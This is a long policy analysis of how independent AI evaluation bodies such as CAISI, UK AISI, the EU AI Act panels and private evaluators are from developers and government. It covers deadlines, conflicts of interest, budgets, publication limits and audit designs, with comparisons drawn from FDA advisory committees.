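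Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result considerably. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data on more years in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and found that approvals clustered before the deadlines. For the most important drugs, the chance of approval in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, was eight times the chance in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the 1992 law.

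They also found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting the strongest warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They suggested that rushed reviewers had cut short the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they called clear errors in the data and controlling for other differences between the drugs, they no longer found a statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both the agency's critics and its defenders had a position to maintain. The objection is still serious, because a difficult drug may both take longer to review and be more likely to cause safety problems later.

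Evidence from outside the American system makes it more plausible that deadlines lead to worse decisions. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more serious side effects, including deaths. There is no obvious reason for difficult drugs to come up for approval just before a holiday, though officials may choose which files to finish first. The evidence is strong that deadlines affect the timing of regulators' decisions, but weaker that they make the decisions worse.

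An AI review would be much shorter than a drug review, and evaluators would have to do much of the testing themselves, while drug reviewers start with the results of the company's trials. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how a few extra days could matter. Its team first thought the flaws in the agent were useless to an attacker, and learned that they were dangerous only after further analysis. An attack that combined the flaws with another kind of attack succeeded about half the time. If the deadline had come before the team finished that analysis, CAISI might have reported the flaws as harmless.

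The two systems also differ in what happens at the deadline. The FDA can refuse a drug, so its staff face pressure to approve one before they are ready. The US evaluation centre cannot stop a release, so a developer could launch its model while the tests were still running. The company or the public might then take "no serious problem found in 30 days" to mean that the model was safe. Evaluators could reduce that danger by stating which tests they hadn't finished.

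A developer can do a lot to ease the time pressure by giving evaluators early access. UK AISI began testing prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards about three months before GPT-5 came out, so it had time to report a weakness, wait for a fix and attack the new version. A developer that waited until the final model was ready would leave evaluators time for one round of testing at most.

### Interpreting the result

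Companies sometimes benefit from an alarming result. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model was so dangerous that it was starting a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests without causing the same alarm.

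*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that UK AISI could help settle the argument because it had tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. The institute needed Anthropic for early access but published its own account of the results. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. In the 32-step attack, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These results supported Anthropic's claim of a large advance.

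AISI also said it could not tell whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no staff defending them and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The April version failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but AISI warned that this showed little about the model's ability to attack the equipment itself, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network.

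A developer writing the same report could have emphasised the full network takeovers and left out the missing defenders, or done the opposite to reassure customers. Readers can only catch this if they know how the test worked. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says evaluators increasingly need to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. The Chatbot Arena dispute is a good reason to also disclose how many versions the developer tried first.

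Evaluators also have to assess a developer's explanation of a bad result. After a safeguard fails, for instance, the company may say that the testers had help no attacker would get. In the joint tests of 2025 this would sometimes have been true, and the evaluators could have checked it by repeating the attack on the public product. They can't check this for an unreleased model unless the developer also gives them a version with its planned safeguards.

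## Staff, budgets and publication in government evaluation bodies

Companies have no known vote at CAISI or UK AISI, but either body could still lose its independence through its hiring, a lack of funding or limits on what it can publish. US politicians argued about all three in 2026.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. But according to the Washington Post, as cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

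The administration was already fighting with Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that the administration had named the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

Burns's past was also a legitimate concern. By May CAISI had testing agreements with five developers, and he had worked for two of them. A director who recused himself from everything involving Anthropic and OpenAI would have missed much of the centre's most important work. But the White House doesn't seem to have applied a general rule about conflicts of interest. There are no reports that anyone objected to Burns's time at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer's *Making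 CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The department's second choice, Chris Fall, had no obvious ties to a frontier developer. He was an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration and then a vice-president of MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, for nearly four years, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official said the job had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the White House had forced Fall out as well. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but in November the centre still didn't have one, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was doing both jobs.

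### What it costs to exclude former laboratory staff

If governments refused to hire anyone who has worked for a developer, they would avoid the problem with Burns but lose many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Transformer reported that CAISI, though small, is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and gave Christiano as its example. Under such a rule, UK AISI could not have hired Jade Leung or Geoffrey Irving, who both came from leading laboratories.

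A body can bar testers from evaluating their former employer's models instead of excluding everyone who has worked for a developer. Suppose 12 of its 20 testers came from developers, four from each of three companies. Excluding all 12 would leave eight testers. If testers only sat out evaluations of their former employer's models, 16 could work on each of the three companies' models, and all 20 could work on models from other developers.

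This kind of recusal may exclude the only four people at the body who know how that company's systems work. It also does nothing about a tester who wants a former employer's rival to fail. The body could reduce both problems by letting former employees advise on how to run a test while someone else decides what the results mean.

UK AISI's staff work inside a ministry, so the civil service's general rules on conflicts of interest apply to them. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) listed Leung's new posts, including a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. It did not explain how the institute handles a leader's past work for a company it tests. Outsiders could more easily trust the institute's findings if it published which staff had stepped aside from which evaluations.

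### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

A government can see an official's past employers on their CV, but it has a harder time guarding against the influence of a future employer, because it may not know who that will be until the official has spent months making decisions about the company.

The best-documented recent case is at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with British public money. ARIA is not an evaluation body, but much of the research it funds involves AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had built the taskforce that became UK AISI, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA pays for a licence to use Anthropic's products.

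On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told Parliament that officials had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards with the department's top civil servant in August. Clifford could remain ARIA's chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and there were safeguards to stop the company from gaining an advantage from what he learned at ARIA. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled commercial discussions with the company and that Clifford had no access to those discussions.

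The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the two roles a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

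He agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor, and the department tightened the terms:

- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time.
- Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could shape the wider AI sector in a way that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He could not use his position to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
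- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, but some of these terms are much easier to enforce than others. Anyone with ARIA's records can check whether it signed a partnership, but there is no way to tell whether a remark Clifford made at Anthropic drew on something he had read at ARIA. That would be a bigger problem with the chair of an evaluation body, who might know the questions in a secret test or the weaknesses of a competitor's unreleased model, and would still know them after stepping aside from a decision.

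Onwurah had asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious to manage through recusal. McDonald did not answer directly but said officials would review how the department handles conflicts. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked the government to publish its assessments and say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy jobs and large technology companies.

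Clifford's move was one of several. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when UK AISI opened, has since taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later argues for caution.

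The hope of a job could also affect evaluators before they leave. Someone who wants to work for a developer might soften a report on its model. But developers also hire people for their skill at finding flaws, so an ambitious evaluator might be especially thorough. The incentive to be lenient is probably stronger for senior officials, whom companies value more for their contacts and knowledge of government than for their testing.

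### How far $10 million goes

CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News. Transformer put the ratio at almost six to one in July, because it counted $15 million for CAISSI this year. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal computer systems. UK AISI also had more than three times as many staff.

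No developer can cut off money from Congress, so CAISI is better protected in this respect than an industry-funded body on the FINRA model would be. But a small budget can make a centre depend on companies for other things. If an experienced evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, $10 million would pay for 20 and leave nothing for computing power. The centre would then have to ask developers for free use of their models, and the developers would decide how much testing it could do. It would also struggle to match a developer's job offer to any of its evaluators.

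Some evidence suggests that UK AISI produces more with its larger budget. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. This isn't a fair count of either body's work, because the companies chose what to list and some of CAISI's findings may be secret. The comparison also can't separate the effect of money from that of better management or access.

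In early June OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI, Gizmodo reported, and it has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is evidence against the idea that developers always want weak evaluators. A well-funded centre could give OpenAI free expert testing and perhaps a more predictable path to release than the negotiations it went through over GPT-5.6. But the centre cannot stop OpenAI from releasing a model. If OpenAI asked for the centre to have that power, that would be stronger evidence that the company would accept a result it disliked.

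The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee worked on in late June, would give the centre a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million, roughly a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. An earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million, more than UK AISI's budget, though Congress would have had to vote separately to provide the money.

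### The halt to public reports

An unpublished evaluation may still help a developer fix its model, but outsiders can't check whether the evaluators did good work or whether someone changed their conclusions.

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which created the NSA's testing framework. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction on 9 June, and Gizmodo summarised its story. CAISI could still test models and share its results with other agencies. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

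The Journal linked the halt to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold some details, because an attacker could use a report to choose a model or learn about a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed, but it is a weaker reason to stop all reports. UK AISI had published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April, with scores and limitations that helped the public judge Anthropic's claims.

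Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the first objection from Congress on 26 June, when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA in testing, but noted that the executive order let the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

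The halt was not total. In July NIST posted on its website a preliminary assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The two bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

If officials allow reports on Chinese models but not American ones, customers will hear only about the Chinese models' weaknesses, and American developers will benefit even if they didn't ask for reports to be withheld. One report can't establish such a pattern, though, and UK AISI's involvement may have made that report harder to suppress. Khanna also cited a report that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations where appropriate. Stopping doesn't fit a policy of publishing whatever makes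 Chinese models look bad.

Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the administration had blocked the reports, taken down the details of the testing agreements and removed two directors. He wanted answers by 1 September. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that ten days before Khanna's letter, five Democratic senators had asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. In November the White House still would not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

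There is no evidence that developers asked for the halt. The halt may have hurt those that wanted an independent source to confirm their claims. But it left developers as the main public source on what American evaluators had found, and they can choose which weaknesses to mention.

Britain publishes more, but it also withholds some information about its testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament. Secrecy can protect a company's launch plans while a test is in progress, but after the launch it mostly protects any company that refused to take part.

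### Closeness to the White House

Cairncross gained influence over the centre's management as well as its reports. In about April, Lutnick invited him and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

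A body can be independent of companies without being independent of the government, and vice versa. When the White House replaced Burns with Fall, it gave CAISI a leader with fewer ties to developers, but it also showed that a director could lose the job in four days because of a former employer. The White House could not dismiss the director of the private Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, but the authority's funding would depend on the companies whose models it might have to criticise.

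The two problems can combine. Transformer reported that the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June resulted from a contest for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. If officials who listen to those business leaders also control what CAISSI reports, a company could get a finding softened without speaking to an evaluator. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the centre's findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". Nobody has produced an example, but one would be hard to find with so few public reports.

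Others think that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the point about prominence. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the evaluations had little apparent effect on the decision. Even an entirely independent evaluator can make no difference if the people in power ignore its findings.

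UK AISI has had more influence partly because its leaders are close to the government. Until the end of September, Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025, the institute appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer reported that the institute's work feeds into regulation and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

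Leung's two jobs also show the drawback of that arrangement. The AI minister credited her with helping to set up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. She was therefore responsible for the institute's technical work while also helping with a policy that depends on AI companies wanting to invest in Britain. There is no sign that this affected an evaluation, but a minister worried about investment could easily have reached her.

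CAISSI faces a similar tension because its home department's main mission is economic growth. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State for this reason, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would require a study of whether it should leave NIST. A move might ease that tension but create other conflicts. The Department of War, for example, is a large customer for AI and was in a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models.

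An evaluation body could benefit from being close to the White House at less risk if its leaders briefed officials there but its evaluators kept the final say over their findings, and if it published a version of those findings that politicians could not edit. CAISSI is close to the White House but does not currently publish such a version. The promised money had not arrived by November, about seven months after Lutnick brought in the two White House officials, though federal budgets move slowly and a new centre of power might still find more money for it.

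## Rules meant to keep industry influence in check

An evaluation body can use companies' knowledge while limiting what they can do with their position. The best evidence on how well such limits work comes from medicine, because drug regulators have relied for decades on experts with industry ties.

### A seat without a vote

When the FDA wants outside advice on a new drug, it convenes a committee of mostly doctors and researchers. They discuss the evidence in public and vote, though the agency can overrule them. Many committees have also had an industry representative, who can join the discussion but not vote. This person doesn't speak for the company seeking approval, which sends its own staff to the meeting.

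Industry representatives seem to have little power. BioPharma Dive reported that they share their views but don't usually drive the discussion. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, the policy researcher Genevieve Kanter says they can still warn a committee about manufacturing or supply problems, which the sponsor generally can't raise unless a member asks.

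In April 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, decided to remove company employees from the agency's committees. They could still attend and speak as members of the public. The FDA made exceptions for committees where the law requires an industry member, and for rare cases in which only a company employee has the necessary expertise. The legal exception could be large, because lawyers have read a 1997 law as requiring an industry representative on every committee created since then.

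Kanter expected the change to make little difference because the representatives already couldn't vote. She thought the industry ties of the scientists who did vote were the harder problem.

Makary wanted to replace the industry members with patients and caregivers, who can also have industry ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped fund. At 11%, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted a group as having no drug-company donors if they found none. They did not test whether these ties affected how the representatives voted.

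The FDA was also using its committees less. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that the agency had held seven committee meetings since President Trump returned to office, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. Makary had partly replaced the committees with panels of scientists he chose himself, many of whom already agreed with him, whereas committee members go through checks for expertise and bias. Removing companies from a committee does little for its independence if an official can bypass it.

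Even without a vote, an industry member of an AI evaluation body could learn about a rival's unreleased model. The body could avoid this by inviting the member to discussions of test methods but not of results.

### How financial ties predict experts' votes

Kanter had studied the voting scientists a decade earlier in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (published as Pham-Kanter, 2014), which compared 1,379 members' votes with the financial interests they had reported. The data covered 15,739 votes at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

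Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties, and those who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor had 4.97 times the odds. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports these results expressed as probabilities, with members overall having a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for those with an interest only in the sponsor and 84% for those on its advisory board alone. Only about 14% of the reported interests involved advisory boards or steering committees, so the 84% figure depends on relatively few people.

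Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear bias. Their odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.16 times those of members without ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An expert who works for several companies may have less reason to please any one of them. But Pham-Kanter compared each group with members who had no ties, and 1.16 is fairly close to the 1.49 for members tied to the sponsor alone. The study is therefore stronger evidence that exclusive ties matter than that ties to several companies are harmless.

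Companies may also hire experts who already favour their drugs, in which case the money didn't change anyone's mind. This hardly matters when choosing a committee, because a member's bias towards the sponsor is as much of a problem whether or not the money caused it.

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank, 2016) reports that two earlier studies found no statistically significant link between financial ties and votes. Pham-Kanter credited her result to a much larger data set. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes new research arguing that conflicts had little practical effect on committees' decisions.

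These findings are compatible, because one biased vote rarely changes a result. Suppose a committee has 12 members and needs seven votes to recommend a drug. Eleven members vote independently, each with a 52% chance of voting yes. The twelfth member's vote decides the result 23.3% of the time. If a tie to the sponsor raises that member's chance of voting yes from 52% to 63%, the drug's chance of a recommendation rises by only 0.233 × 11, or about 2.6 percentage points. With three such members, it rises by nearly eight points.

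About 13% of the members at a typical FDA meeting had a reported conflict, or one to two people out of 12. An AI body could easily have a higher share, because many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for a developer.

Pham-Kanter's results suggest that an AI evaluation body should worry most about an expert who advises only the company under review. An expert who advises Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may be fairer to each of them, but could still favour all three over the public on questions such as how strict a test should be. A study of votes on individual drugs can't show how large this bias would be.

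### Separate rooms for companies and experts

The EU's AI Act puts company representatives and independent experts in different bodies. The European Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026.

Companies can join the Advisory Forum, whose 174 appointed members were chosen from more than 700 applicants. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and large companies within the commercial group. Members serve for two years and can serve a second term. The three European standards organisations and the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies have permanent places. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents member states, requests them. The Commission must also consult the forum before it requests a standard or writes its own common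 specifications.

The Scientific Panel has 60 expert members and concentrates on general-purpose models. The Act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, publish a declaration of their interests, and take instructions from nobody. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert without waiting for a request, and the Commission can then use its powers to evaluate the model.

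This division is sensible. Companies can explain what a rule would cost them, but they have no seat on the body that can issue warnings about their models. However, the division is only six months old, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions.

The forum's balance is open to dispute. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, or about a fifth. ECNL, a civil society group with a member on the forum, has an interest in a larger share for such groups. Companies may not hold all of the other four-fifths, because academics and public bodies can also be non-commercial. ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger, because the Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, and by then it had worked on several important guidelines without the forum's advice.

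Companies also have other ways to reach officials. Those that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have their own Signatory Taskforce, which discussed the safety and security chapter at its fourth meeting, according to the European Commission. A developer could get more from a small meeting about its own obligations than from holding one of 174 seats.

Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, is represented on both bodies, so they are not completely separate either. The overlap is minor because Tecnalia doesn't build frontier models, but a company could gain some influence over the panel by paying for research at an expert's institution. The declarations of interests will help outsiders notice such links only if experts have to list their employers' funders as well as their own.

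The European Commission did not exclude everyone with an industry background from the panel. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists frontier AI and industry among the panel's areas of experience.

### Separating the money from the standards

The specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations who want neutral funding for standards would split a standards body's work into three separately funded parts. One organisation would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Another would build and maintain the shared testing equipment that companies could pay for, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that already runs AI benchmarks. Evaluators would use both.

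The proposal would stop a developer from threatening to cut the budget of those who write its rules, while still using industry money to cover a large technical expense. The main difficulty is that equipment affects what evaluators can measure. Companies might pay for excellent software to test a model's hacking ability but neglect the tools needed to detect deception, and a specification that called for a deception test would then do little good. To prevent this, the organisation writing the specifications could also decide what the equipment must be able to do.

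Under the proposed ban on industry money, someone else would have to pay for the specifications. Congress has given the US evaluation centre little money, and many of the philanthropists interested in AI safety hold shares in AI companies. The ban may also be stricter than necessary, since developers could not punish anyone by withholding a compulsory fee.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, which would keep industry money out of the evaluations. Its candidates include MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they have little chance to earn money from developers.

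But these centres depend on the government instead. They already hold defence contracts, and the federation wants the Defense Department to choose the assessors. The department has been in a dispute with Anthropic, and an assessor might hesitate to clear a model from a company that its main customer disliked. Adding an assessor would also take time, which matters if evaluators have at most 30 days.

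Neither proposal would guarantee evaluators access to the models they need. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal acknowledges this and warns that a body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what companies let it see.

### Conflict-of-interest rules for private evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so their industry ties matter as much as those of government staff. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Transluce is also one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

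AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in. The developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including some shareholdings and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum followed this with an open letter signed by more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should never accept payment that depends on what they find. It also says developers should give evaluators the access of a senior employee and limit redactions to matters such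 as security and privacy.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules have serious gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the employment question covers only people who work for a company at the time of the evaluation, so somebody who left OpenAI last month, or who has a job offer from Anthropic, could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

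He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market flotation, where one evaluator was discussing a job with the company but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He learned of the talks from METR's own published disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. He also cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's checklist does not list that recent job.

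Bak-Coleman also objects that the rule against control covers only the developer under evaluation, not its competitors. OpenAI's assessors include Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines, which lets an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

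Two of his criticisms would be harder to address with a longer checklist. Evaluators may soften a report because they want the developer to invite them back, and no disclosure form can remove that incentive. The forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But a developer could honour the whole contract and then choose a different evaluator for the next one.

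Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced links between AI companies, the billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and the evaluators those charities support. He argues that routing money through a charity doesn't necessarily remove the investor's influence, and that AEF-1 lets donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed.

These links show who might have influence, but not that anyone used it. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but gives no example of a donor changing a finding. Donors can also want opposite things. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, has received donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, told The Decoder that these employees wanted more accountability. Some donors may prefer alarming results because they already believe AI is dangerous, which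 would be a different bias from the one Bak-Coleman describes.

His argument about public trust is stronger. Under METR's own policy, staff consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. An outsider can't make that judgement without knowing about recent jobs and large donors' investments.

People involved with the forum had answered his first post by pointing him to AEF-1. There was no sign of a public reply to his detailed criticisms by 5 December, two days after he published them. AEF-1 could easily fix the employment gap by adding a question about jobs held in the past four years, and this wouldn't have to exclude former laboratory staff. Journals ask authors to disclose recent jobs but don't usually ban them from publishing.

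Disclosure works only if somebody checks it. Kanter and Mankowitz found that patient and consumer representatives' ties to advocacy groups often went undisclosed at FDA meetings. The section of the FDA's form where representatives might have reported these ties is vaguely titled "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form. The agency can also grant waivers that let members take part despite an apparent conflict, and it has never published them.

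### Audits that companies cannot refuse

A developer can currently avoid a strict evaluator by hiring another one or by refusing to be evaluated. The Frontier Model Forum says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". A legal requirement to be evaluated would remove the option to refuse.

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The audits will be annual, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

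An annual audit would not replace testing before release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than six months after launching Fable 5, so an auditor who visited once a year could miss a whole generation of models. Audits are better suited to practices that change slowly, such as how a company records failed tests or who can approve a release.

A duty to hire an auditor also achieves little if the auditor isn't independent. In the White House accord of 29 September, leading companies agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticizes the accord for lacking a definition of independence, criteria for who is qualified, and rules for handling conflicts (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm could therefore help design a developer's safety controls and then audit them. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would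 probably bring it business, but the accord does lack these provisions.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides unusually good evidence about who should choose auditors. The state required polluting factories to have outside audits, but the factories picked and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes what happened when a random group of factories instead had randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. The results may also not fully apply to AI, because smoke is easier to measure than what an AI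 model might do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job, so developers could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The federation compares this with the financial auditing of public companies, which is done by private firms and overseen by a board that the government supervises. Public companies, however, choose their own auditors.

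Developers would join the clearinghouse and pay its fees voluntarily, so a company that disliked its assigned auditor could leave and take its money with it. Illinois's law and the clearinghouse would therefore work better together, with the law requiring an audit and the clearinghouse assigning the auditor. Both would need more auditors than now exist. If only three firms could do the work, a developer would soon know all three, and each firm might hope for a consulting contract from that developer later.

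### What each safeguard leaves open

Companies can influence an evaluation through votes, advice, money, jobs or access to their models, and most safeguards deal with only one or two of these.

| Safeguard | What it stops a company from doing | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting seat | Voting on a decision | Persuade voting members, or pay them as advisers |
| Separate expert panel | Sending its staff to judge its own models | Lobby officials directly |
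| Standards written without industry money | Threatening the standard-writers' budget | Offer free drafts and technical help |
| Conflict-of-interest disclosure | Hiding the ties that the form covers | Offer an evaluator a job later |
| Required audits | Refusing an audit | Choose a lenient auditor, if the law allows |
| Neutral assignment of auditors | Choosing a lenient auditor | Give the auditor poor information |
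| Legal right of access | Withholding a model | Provide only what the law requires |

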